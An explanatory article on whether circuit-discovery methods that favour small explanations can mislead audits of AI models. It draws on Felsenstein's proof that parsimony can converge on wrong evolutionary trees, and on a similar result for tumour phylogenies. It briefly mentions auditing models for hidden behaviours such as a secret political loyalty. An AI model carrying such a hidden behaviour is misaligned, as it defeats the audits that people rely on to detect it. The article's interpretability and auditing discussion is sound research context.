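# Can a preference for simple circuit explanations mislead audits of AI models?

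## How do auditors explain a model by a circuit, and why do they prefer small ones?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a neural network does by its internal parts and computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's techniques as aimed at "succinctly explaining the behavior of neural networks". The explanation is often a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits look for a small one, which is a form of parsimony, the rule of choosing the explanation that posits the fewest elements. Biologists have used the same rule to reconstruct evolutionary trees, and in 1978 Joseph Felsenstein proved that it can become more certain to produce a wrong tree as data accumulate. Whether circuits carry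 a similar risk depends on how researchers find them and at what point in the process they favour small ones.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" more broadly, to mean outside experts checking a developer's systems, practices and safety claims with access to non-public information. Some auditors only converse with the model, while others also examine its internal activity, which requires tools like the ones below.

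### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position. Both read from a shared running state, the residual stream, and add their output to it. The model uses the final state to compute a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so a researcher can examine what one head or MLP layer contributes without having to interpret the whole model at once.

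Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as a formula. If $y_0$ is the initial vector and $y_j$ the output of component $j$, then component $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big).$$

Each component's input is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Each term can therefore count as an edge, a connection between two components, which makes the model a graph. For example, a head in layer 2 has a direct edge to a head in layer 9.

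The number of edges depends on how finely one divides the model. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts 2,041 edges in it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000, because it treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies.

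A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. To run it on its own, a researcher has to replace the signals its components would receive from the rest of the model, which is called ablation. The replacement can be zero, the signal's average over many inputs, or the signal that the same edge carries on a different prompt. Zero is the simplest choice but somewhat arbitrary, since later components may rely on the average value as a constant offset. Many researchers now prefer the signal from another prompt because it keeps the activity within the range that the model normally produces.

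### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

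Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by hand. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence, but along chosen paths they replaced one head's signal with its signal on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head had been contributing to it along that path. They then looked for the heads that fed into those heads, and repeated this step towards the input. The search found 26 heads in seven classes. In each label below, the first number gives the layer and the second gives the head, both counted from zero.

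| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each token which token came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has already occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
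| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the same name and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate when an experimenter removes the name movers |

Most of this amounts to a short algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The last two classes fit it less neatly. When the team patched heads 10.7 and 11.10, the logit difference rose, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge and avoid heavy penalties when it is wrong.

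Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Even head 10.7 changed sign and pushed slightly towards the right name. The team counted eight backups, using a 2% effect cut-off that they call arbitrary. The eight do not all behave alike. Four closely resemble the name movers, two copy both names equally, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The team guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random units during training and so rewards a network for having spares.

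Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for judging the result, which the field still uses. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when they ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, and let $F(M)$ be the same average for the full model.

- Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is why people quote the circuit's faithfulness as 87%.
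- Completeness is the degree to which the circuit includes everything in the model that contributes to the behaviour. The test removes the same set of components $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and asks whether $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ stays small for every $K$ inside $C$.
- Minimality means that the circuit has no superfluous parts. For each component $v$ there should be some set $K$ such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference: $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

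A toy case from the same work shows why faithfulness is not enough. If a model has two identical pathways and either is sufficient for the behaviour, a circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But removing that pathway from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit unable to produce the behaviour, while the model still produces it through the other pathway. The case also explains why the minimality test includes $K$, since removing one pathway affects the behaviour only if the other has already been removed.

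The indirect-object circuit was less complete than its 87% suggests. A full test would cover all of the roughly 67 million subsets of its 26 heads, so the team tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad cases found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original score. A smaller version without the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads with blurrier attention patterns had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete. The analysis also left the MLP layers alone, although the model cannot do the task when all of them after the first are removed.

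The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should make errors more common. With an extra sentence about Mary in the middle, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra sentence about John did not cause such an increase.

GPT-2 small is far smaller than the models auditors examine today, and researchers no longer need to trace every circuit by hand. They now use the indirect-object task mainly as a benchmark, to compare a new method's output with an answer already worked out in detail.

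### Where parsimony enters

An automated method needs a rule for deciding which edges to keep, and someone has to choose the number in that rule that sets how strongly to favor small circuits.

Conmy and colleagues turned the manual procedure into an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input, taking out one edge at a time. After each removal it compares the next-token predictions of the full model $G$ with those of the remaining subgraph $H$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they part. The edge $e$ stays out for good if

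$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau .$$

This is the same as a greedy search for the subgraph with the lowest value of $D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)+\tau|H|$, where $|H|$ is the number of edges, because deleting an edge lowers that sum exactly when the inequality holds. So $\tau$ is a penalty per edge, and raising it yields smaller circuits that match the full model less closely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between minimality and faithfulness. In one of the original tests, on sentences where GPT-2 small must fill in a year later than one already given, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which human researchers had already found.

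The indirect-object task was harder for ACDC. When Conmy and colleagues measured performance by logit difference, ACDC missed the negative heads. Removing such a head improves the logit difference, so ACDC's rule always allows the removal. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads, but only at very small values of $\tau$.

Testing edges one by one is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of all ablations together from a gradient. If an edge carries the signal $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the ordinary prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the altered one, and $L$ is the measure of performance, the edge's attribution score is

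$$\Delta_e L=(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The method ranks edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top $k$, so the researcher sets the circuit's size directly. The scores are rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they correlated only weakly with the effects of actual ablations ($R^2=0.27$). Even so, attribution patching matched hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC did. In the more recent *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, however, circuits found by a refined version of attribution patching recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

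Edge pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, treats the search as an optimisation problem. Each edge from $j$ to $i$ gets a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and the receiving component sees the blend $z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j$, where $\tilde y_j$ is the signal from the altered prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to solve

$$\min_{C}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(p_G\,\|\,p_C)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c .$$

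The constant $c$ is the share of edges that must be removed. In practice, training enforces this by adding the penalty $\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$ to the loss, where $s$ is the current share of removed edges and $t$ is the target. After training, a threshold rounds every mask to 0 or 1. On a version of the indirect-object task with many templates, edge pruning found circuits that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, a far larger model, it found a circuit that matched the full model's performance on a logic task with 0.04% of the edges.

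Senthil Kumar instead minimises the number of edges, while requiring that accuracy fall by no more than 0.05 and that the model's general ability to predict text stay within 5% of the original. His method also retrains the model slightly as it prunes, so that the behaviour moves into fewer connections. On the indirect-object task, this left 24 heads, 17 of which had roles documented in earlier work. A circuit of matched accuracy in the unaltered model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role.

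Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply parsimony to the model's activity rather than to its wiring. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the common explanation is that models pack more concepts into their vectors than the vectors have dimensions. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite an activity vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its units are called latents, while a feature is a direction that the model really uses; a latent may or may not match one. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the loss is

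$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where $z$ lists the latents' activations and $\hat x$ is the vector that the SAE rebuilds from them. The first term punishes poor reconstruction, and the second punishes the total size of the activations. What people actually want to keep low is L0, the average number of latents active on an input, but a count gives no gradient to train on. The substitute has a side effect, in that it also shrinks the activations of latents that ought to be strong.

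Gao and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero, so L0 is fixed at $k$ and the loss contains only the reconstruction error. They trained one with 16 million latents on the activity of GPT-4. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes another variant, JumpReLU, which penalises L0 itself and trains on an approximate gradient. With all of these methods, someone still has to choose $\lambda$ or $k$.

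### Few edges, few latents, few weights

People also use "sparse" in a third sense, to describe a model whose own weights are mostly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller in the weight-sparse models than in an ordinary model with the same training loss. The circuit that decides whether a string ends in a single or a double quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each edge is one non-zero weight, a much finer unit than a connection between two heads.

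A low edge count is a property of someone's description of one behaviour in a given model. A low L0 is also a property of a description, but one that covers the activity at one place in the model on each input, whatever the behaviour. Having few non-zero weights is a property of the model itself, imposed by training. A low value on one of these measures does not guarantee a low value on the others. A circuit of a dozen edges may run through heads that do complicated things inside, and Senthil Kumar points out that an edge count leaves this out. An SAE with a low L0 may draw on a dictionary of millions of features. Weight-sparse training offers no direct help with a model that a company has already built in the ordinary way, though Gao and colleagues report early attempts to couple a sparse model to a dense one. They expect that weight-sparse models will probably never reach the frontier of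 capability, because they are so inefficient to train and run.

### The reasons for wanting few

The most common argument for small circuits is that a person has to read them. Gao and colleagues spent about a working day on each circuit they interpreted, even though these were pruned circuits from weight-sparse models. Size also limits which checks are possible. Senthil Kumar calculates that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs of edges, which a computer can test exhaustively, whereas a circuit of 400 edges has $2^{400}$ subsets, too many to test. Researchers mostly treat smallness as a stand-in for something harder to measure; Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) conjectures that the regularities a model exploits often correspond to concepts that people use for the same task,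 so a compressed description has a good chance of being understandable. It calls this conjecture the weak principle of explanatory optimism. The paper speaks of a "pragmatic *hope*", and its formal results do not assume the conjecture.

A stronger claim is that language models carry out their capabilities through small subnetworks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) call this the "circuit hypothesis" in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists a version of it among the field's key assumptions, namely that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the behaviour and that a sparse subset of the network runs that algorithm. Support for the hypothesis comes largely from pruning studies, in which engineers delete a large share of a network's connections and lose little performance. If the hypothesis is right, there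 is more reason than convenience to prefer a small circuit, because only a few parts of the network produce the behaviour and a larger circuit includes parts that play no role in it. SAEs rest on a similar idea, that an ordinary model approximates a much larger network in which every concept has its own unit and few units are active at once.

A statistical argument, which the literature on circuits seldom spells out, also favours small circuits. An explanation with many free parts can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the prompts the researcher happened to use, and limiting the number of parts leaves less room for that. Conmy and colleagues make a similar argument, that a circuit that keeps the KL divergence low with fewer edges is less likely to include parts that play no role in the behaviour. They also ran circuit searches on "reset" networks, controls that lack the trained model's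 ability. Two of the methods they compared with ACDC, both of which prune whole components, still improved their scores on these networks, which suggests that such searches can find circuits that do not exist. Bhaskar and colleagues guard against overfitting differently, by searching for the circuit on one set of prompts and measuring its faithfulness on another.

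## Why can the simplest evolutionary tree be the wrong one, however much data there is?

Felsenstein's *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* (1978) describes an error that more data does not remove, because it comes from the rule for choosing a tree. His proof needs only four species and some algebra. Overfitting, by contrast, is mostly a problem of too little data, since the accidents of a small sample matter less as the sample grows.

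### Scoring a tree by counting changes

An evolutionary tree shows which species share their most recent ancestors. Biologists have to infer the branching because nobody observed it. There are about 34 million possible trees for ten species and more than $10^{38}$ for thirty (Steel, 2014, *Tracing evolutionary links between species*).

The data are a table showing the state of each character in each species. A character can be an anatomical trait, such as the presence of wings, or a single position in a stretch of DNA. Maximum parsimony, which Camin and Sokal brought into the field in 1965, finds the smallest number of changes along a candidate tree's branches that could have produced the states we see today for each character. The tree's score is the sum of these numbers over all characters, and the method selects the tree with the lowest score.

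With four species A, B, C and D there are only three trees to compare, if we ignore the question of where the oldest ancestor sits. They are (AB)(CD), (AC)(BD) and (AD)(BC), where the brackets show who is grouped with whom. Each has a branch to every species and a middle branch joining the two pairs. If a character has two states, 0 and 1, it can show 16 patterns across the four species, and most of them are no help:

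- In 2 patterns all four species agree, which takes no changes on any tree.
- In 8 patterns one species differs from the rest, which takes one change on any tree, on the branch leading to that species.
- In 6 patterns the species split two against two. If A and B share one state while C and D share the other, (AB)(CD) needs a single change, on its middle branch. The other two trees need two changes.

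Let $n_{AB}$ be the number of characters that group A with B and C with D, and define $n_{AC}$ and $n_{AD}$ in the same way. The three trees then have scores $S-n_{AB}$, $S-n_{AC}$ and $S-n_{AD}$, where $S$ is the same for all three. So for four species, the most parsimonious tree is the one whose grouping is supported by the most characters.

### How a method can get worse with more data

A method of estimation is statistically consistent if its estimate is certain to converge to the truth as data accumulate without limit. A method can be consistent without being the best one available. Felsenstein illustrates this with the centre of a bell curve, where the sample mean is the maximum likelihood estimate but the sample median also converges to the right value. Parsimony is likewise cruder than a full statistical treatment, but unlike the median, it is not always consistent.

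Felsenstein called an inconsistent method "positively misleading" when it converges on one particular wrong answer, which is worse than never settling on an answer. The philosopher Haber points out in *Positively Misleading Errors* that this convergence looks much like success to researchers. A second or larger sample will usually expose a false pattern that came from an unlucky sample, but when the method is positively misleading, a second sample will tend to agree with the first, and even a complete data set would give the wrong answer.

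The point mattered in the 1970s because biologists were defending parsimony as a way to test trees. On this view, the most parsimonious tree is a bold hypothesis, and each new character is an attempt to refute it. The tree fails if another one can now account for the data with fewer changes. Haber notes that a wrong tree can survive these tests too. After thousands of them, it would look very well supported. Felsenstein worked out when this will happen.

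### The four-species proof

Suppose the true tree is (AB)(CD). The branches to A and C are long, either because they cover more time or because evolution ran faster along them, and a character changes state along each with probability $P$. The branches to B and D and the middle branch are short, and a character changes state along each with probability $Q$, which is below one half. Characters can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and they evolve independently with the same probabilities.

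We want to know how often each of the two-against-two patterns turns up. The position of the root does not affect the answer, so we can start in state 0 at the junction next to A and B. Take the case where A and C end up in state 1 while B and D end up in state 0. A must have changed and B must not, which has probability $P(1-Q)$. At the far end of the middle branch there are two possibilities:

- The state there is still 0, after which C changed and D did not. This has probability $(1-Q)\cdot P(1-Q)$.
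- The state there became 1, after which C kept it and D changed back. This has probability $Q\cdot(1-P)Q$.

The mirror image, with B and D in state 1, counts as support for the same tree and works out at $(1-P)Q^2(1-Q)$. Adding it in, and treating the other two trees in the same way, gives

$$p_{AB}=PQ\big[(1-P)(1-Q)^2+PQ^2\big]+(1-P)Q(1-Q)^2$$

$$p_{AC}=P(1-Q)\big[P(1-Q)^2+(1-P)Q^2\big]+(1-P)Q^2(1-Q)$$

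$$p_{AD}=PQ(1-Q)^2+(1-P)Q\big[P(1-Q)^2+(1-P)Q^2\big]$$

Felsenstein calls the remaining algebra "tedious", but the differences come out neatly:

$$p_{AC}-p_{AD}=(1-2Q)(P-Q)^2$$

$$p_{AB}-p_{AC}=(1-2Q)\big[Q(1-Q)-P^2\big]$$

The first difference is positive whenever $P$ and $Q$ differ, so in the long run (AD)(BC) never wins. The second is negative when $P^2$ is greater than $Q(1-Q)$. Parsimony is therefore consistent here only if

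$$P^2\le Q(1-Q).$$

By the law of large numbers, the share of characters showing each pattern approaches that pattern's probability as the sample grows. If $P^2$ is above the limit, the pattern that puts A with C will eventually become and remain more common than the competing patterns, and parsimony will join the two long branches. Biologists call this error long-branch attraction, and the combinations of branch lengths that produce it the Felsenstein zone.

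### A worked case

Let $P=0.4$ and $Q=0.1$. Then $P^2=0.16$ and $Q(1-Q)=0.09$, so we are inside the zone. The expected counts are as follows.

| Tree | Species that share a state | Probability | Count in 1,000 characters | Count in 100,000 characters | Parsimony score for 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (AB)(CD), the true tree | A with B, C with D | 0.068 | 68 | 6,820 | 908 |
| (AC)(BD), joining the long branches | A with C, B with D | 0.124 | 124 | 12,420 | 852 |
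| (AD)(BC) | A with D, B with C | 0.052 | 52 | 5,220 | 924 |

The other 755 or so characters in each thousand have no effect on the choice.

With 100 characters, the wrong tree leads the true one by 5 or 6 votes on average, and in roughly one sample in ten the true tree ties or wins by chance. With 1,000 characters, the average lead is 56 votes with a standard deviation of about 14, so the lead would have to fall four standard deviations below its average for the true tree to catch up. With 100,000 characters, the average lead is 5,600 and the standard deviation is still only about 138. The lead grows in proportion to the number of characters, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. As a biologist collects more data, the chance of getting the right tree by luck therefore falls to practically zero.

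### Why the wrong pattern is commoner

Parsimony relies on a single change on the middle branch, which leaves A and B in one state and C and D in the other. In the worked case, the probability of such a change and no others is 0.029. The probability of changes on both long branches and nowhere else is 0.117, four times as high. Biologists call these parallel changes because two lineages have reached the same state separately. Under parsimony, they are interpreted as a single change in a shared ancestor, because that explanation requires fewer changes.

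In Felsenstein's words, the condition for failure is essentially that "parallel changes exceed informative, nonparallel changes". When $P$ and $Q$ are both small, the pattern for the true tree has probability close to $Q$ and the pattern for the wrong tree close to $P^2$. Failure therefore occurs roughly when two changes on long branches are more likely than one change on a short branch.

Parallel changes can happen by chance. In Haber's introductory story about four species of sheep, they have a shared cause: two lineages move into the mountains separately and come to resemble each other because they face the same conditions. A biologist who groups the sheep by similarity will put the mountain species together, and measuring more traits will strengthen the apparent evidence for that grouping. Felsenstein's model has no such pressure. Each character has just two states, so if it starts at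 0 and changes once on each of the two long branches, both species end up at 1. DNA has four states at each position, so such coincidences are rarer, but they still happen.

The scores in the table also show how many changes parsimony misses. Across the five branches, the expected number of changes is $2P+3Q=1.1$ per character, or 1,100 in a thousand characters. Even on the true tree, the most economical reconstruction has only 908. The wrong tree scores better because its reconstruction leaves out even more of the changes that occurred.

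### How unequal the branches must be

For $Q=0.1$, parsimony fails once $P$ is above 0.3, so the long branches need to be only a little over three times as likely to change as the short ones. Parsimony can also fail when change is rare, but the branches have to be more unequal the rarer change gets. If $Q$ is 1%, it fails once $P$ is above roughly 10%, or about 10 times $Q$, and if $Q$ is 0.01%, it fails once $P$ is above 1%, or about 100 times $Q$.

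This reconciles the result with Felsenstein's 1973 proof that Camin and Sokal's form of parsimony gives the right answer when change is rare enough. In that proof, the ratio of $P$ to $Q$ stays fixed while both shrink towards zero, and for any fixed ratio, small enough values satisfy the condition.

Parsimony can also fail when changes are irreversible and the tree is rooted. The 1978 paper begins with three species and characters that can go from 0 to 1 but never back, and every value of $Q$ has a range of $P$ for which parsimony converges to the wrong tree. In that example, the compatibility method fails under exactly the same conditions. It looks for the largest set of characters that could each have changed just once on the same tree, so it also treats coincidences as evidence of shared ancestry.

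Felsenstein said that the model had "severe limitations", since real characters are seldom independent and hardly ever all follow the same probabilities. He also allowed that readers might find the conditions for failure so extreme that the result counted in parsimony's favour. But he rejected the reply that the model can be ignored because it is unrealistic, since that leaves parsimony's behaviour in realistic conditions unknown. He concluded that methods for inferring evolutionary trees must be considered "guilty until proven innocent". He preferred likelihood methods, though he thought that biologists would rarely have a model of evolution they could fully believe.

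### Does it happen with real species?

Simulations show a sharp boundary between the branch lengths at which parsimony succeeds and those at which it fails. *Analysis of long branch extraction and long branch shortening* reports runs with six species in which parsimony found the right tree in all 100 trials for some branch lengths and in none of the 100 for others. The study also tested trees on which the long branches do belong together. Parsimony's bias looks like accuracy on these trees, because it tends to join long branches anyway.

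The error is hard to count in nature because nobody can look up the true tree, and an analysis that joins two long branches may be right. Biologists disagree about how often long-branch attraction has misled them, but the conditions for it are common. *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics* describes differences in evolutionary rate between lineages as almost universal in real data sets and often large, and adds that researchers have regularly found the artefact in published trees. The strength of this evidence varies from case to case, since it is usually that another method or another kind of data gives a different tree.

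Recoding the same data does not necessarily help. Treating a run of $k$ neighbouring DNA positions as a single character with many more states makes two lineages less likely to match by accident. However, *On the statistical inconsistency of Maximum Parsimony for k-tuple-site data* (2017) discusses a proof by Mike Steel and David Penny that, for four sequences, parsimony on the grouped positions is inconsistent exactly when parsimony on single positions is. Adding species can help more than adding characters, because a relative that splits off partway along a long branch breaks it into shorter ones. A simple way to check a suspected case is to remove one of the two long-branched species and run the analysis again. If the other one moves to a different place on the tree, the two were probably grouped by long-branch attraction.

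Parsimony can also fail in the same way without parallel change, because different genes in the same species can have different family trees. Rickert (2025) maps branch lengths at which these differences make parsimony inconsistent when it is applied to many genes joined end to end. Haber suspects that positively misleading errors also occur well outside biology. His main candidate is the old practice of giving sodium bicarbonate to patients whose blood had turned acidic during a severe infection. Doctors saw patients improve and became more confident with each case, but later work suggested that the benefit came from the saline in which the bicarbonate was dissolved. The resemblance is informal, because the medical example has no defined estimator and no proof of convergence on the wrong treatment.

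### Counting errors instead of changes

A recent proof comes from cancer research. The cells of a tumour descend from a common ancestor and pick up mutations as they divide, so researchers can build a family tree from the mutations that individual cells carry. Because tumours evolve over a fairly short time, researchers often assume a perfect phylogeny, in which each mutation arises exactly once and no descendant loses it. This rules out parallel changes. With clean data and at least one mutation on every internal branch, only one tree fits, and it is easy to find.

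Sequencing a single cell often misses mutations that are present and sometimes reports ones that are absent. A common remedy is to look for the tree that fits the data after the fewest corrections, or "flips", each of which changes one entry in the table from present to absent or the reverse. This is parsimony again, except that it counts measurement errors instead of evolutionary changes. One would naturally expect it to find the true tree if the errors are unbiased and there are enough mutations.

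*Statistical Inconsistency of Error-correction Objectives for Perfect Phylogenies* (Satas, Myers and Shah, July 2026) proves that choosing the tree that requires the least error correction can be inconsistent, meaning that it may not recover the true tree however much data there is. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of missing a mutation that is present and $\beta$ the probability of reporting one that is absent. For any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between zero and one half, and any weights assigned to correcting the two kinds of error, the method is inconsistent for some true tree and set of branch lengths. No error rate above zero is therefore low enough to guarantee consistency for every tree, but at a given error rate the method may still work well for many trees.

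The paper attributes this to absorption. A tree absorbs an error when the garbled pattern can be read as a clean one from a different branch. The paper's example compares two trees for four cells. The balanced tree ((A,B),(C,D)) has two pairs, while in the caterpillar tree (((A,B),C),D) the cells branch off one after another. Suppose a mutation arose on the trunk, the branch ancestral to all four cells, so its true pattern is 1111.

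- If sequencing misses it in D, the data show 1110. The balanced tree has no branch leading to just A, B and C, so it needs one flip, which is the correct number of errors. The caterpillar has such a branch. It can place the mutation there and needs no flips at all.
- If sequencing misses it in both A and B, the data show 0011. Now the balanced tree can place the mutation on the branch leading to C and D at no cost, and the caterpillar needs one flip.

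At a miss rate of 20%, which the team treats as realistic for single-cell data, the pattern with one miss has a probability of about 10% and the pattern with two misses about 2.6%. Mutations on the trunk therefore favour the caterpillar on average, even when the balanced tree is true. Mutations on other branches may favour the true tree, so the outcome depends on how many mutations arise on each branch.

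The proof itself gets by with three cells. Let the true tree be ((A,B),C) and the rival (A,(B,C)), and consider mutations that arose in C alone, with true pattern 001. Only two of the eight patterns that could appear in the data cost more on one tree than on the other. The pattern 011 is free on the rival and takes a single false report, in B. The pattern 110 is free on the true tree, but it takes two false reports and a miss. Their probabilities are

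$$\Pr(011)=(1-\beta)\,\beta\,(1-\alpha),\qquad \Pr(110)=\beta^2\alpha,$$

and the first is larger whenever both error rates are below one half. So every mutation in C alone favours the rival on average, and if enough of the mutations arise there, the rival wins. Satas and colleagues then make the branch to B a little longer than the branch to A, which leaves this rival as the single cheapest tree. The method is then positively misleading in Felsenstein's sense.

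This small example needs a very lopsided tree. With a miss rate of 20% and a false-report rate of 1%, the branch to C would have to carry about 80 times as many mutations as the branch shared by A and B. The theorem would matter little in practice if larger trees all had to be this lopsided.

### How often absorption picks the wrong tree

Satas and colleagues therefore measured how common the failure is in trees of five to nine cells, with error rates typical of single-cell sequencing. For each size they generated 500 trees, and for each tree they drew 1,000 sets of branch lengths under each of four models. They compared every true tree with its neighbours, the trees reached by swapping two adjacent groups, and recorded a failure if any neighbour had a lower expected cost. The expected cost is what the method would arrive at with unlimited data, so small samples did not cause these failures.

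| Branch-length model | Failures with 5 cells | Failures with 9 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced: all branches of similar length | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |
| Non-informative: every set of lengths equally likely | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Heavy trunk: a long trunk, other branches random | 34.8% | 46.8% |
| Clade-weighted: branches with more descendants tend to be longer | 11.8% | 51.3% |

As in Felsenstein's example, unequal branch lengths cause most of the failures, though the mechanism is different. The clade-weighted model may be the most worrying, because standard models of how lineages coalesce predict branch lengths roughly like those it uses. The failure rates are also probably underestimates, because a tree that beats all its neighbours may still lose to a more distant tree. When the team compared true trees of nine cells under the clade-weighted model with a caterpillar tree two swaps away,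 the caterpillar won about half the time.

The method can also fail when branch lengths are equal. The team separately tested a few selected trees with exactly equal branches, using a grid of error rates up to one half. For trees with nine cells, more than 50% of the grid produced a failure for at least one pair of trees. Most of those failures were at high error rates, which is consistent with the very low figure for balanced branches in the table. It is still unknown whether some error rate is low enough to make the method safe for trees of any size with equal branches.

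The wrong trees also tend to resemble one another. With a miss rate of 20% and a false-report rate of 1%, the selected trees are closer than the true trees to a "caterpillar" shape, in which branches split off one at a time from a single line. When false reports are very common, the bias is towards balanced trees instead. The difference matters to cancer researchers, who want to know whether tumours evolve in a single line or branch into competing lineages, and some have used methods of this type to find out. If every patient's data have similar error rates, the same distortion could appear in many tumours and look like a biological pattern.

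Satas and colleagues say they are not calling for these methods to be abandoned. Inconsistent estimators are widely used and often work well enough, and a wrong tree that is close to the true one may still get most of the relationships right. The simulations stop at nine cells because the computation covers every possible pattern, and the number of patterns doubles with each added cell. The simulations also don't show how many published conclusions about real tumours would change, which the team leaves to future work.

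## Did likelihood methods solve the problem for evolutionary trees?

Likelihood methods remove the bias in Felsenstein's example if the biologist has the right model of how characters change and adds up the possibilities for everything unseen. Both conditions are hard to meet. James Farris's 1973 likelihood method picked the best-fitting ancestors instead of adding up the possibilities, and it returned the same trees as parsimony. Ordinary likelihood methods can also converge on a wrong tree if evolutionary rates shift over time in ways the model leaves out.

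### Adding up the unseen ancestors

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. In *The Contest Between Parsimony and Likelihood*, the philosopher Elliott Sober points out that a tree alone does not determine this probability. Calculating it also requires a model of evolutionary change and values for the model's parameters, such as the probability of a change on each branch.

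In Felsenstein's four-species example, the true tree is (AB)(CD), and the probability of change is 0.4 on the long branches to A and C and 0.1 on the other three. Suppose a character has state 1 in A and C and state 0 in B and D. Its state could have been 0 or 1 at the junction next to A and B, and likewise at the junction next to C and D, so there are four possible histories.

| State next to A and B | State next to C and D | Branches with a change | Probability |
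|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, C | 0.0583 |
| 0 | 1 | A, middle, D | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0 | B, middle, C | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 1 | B, D | 0.0016 |

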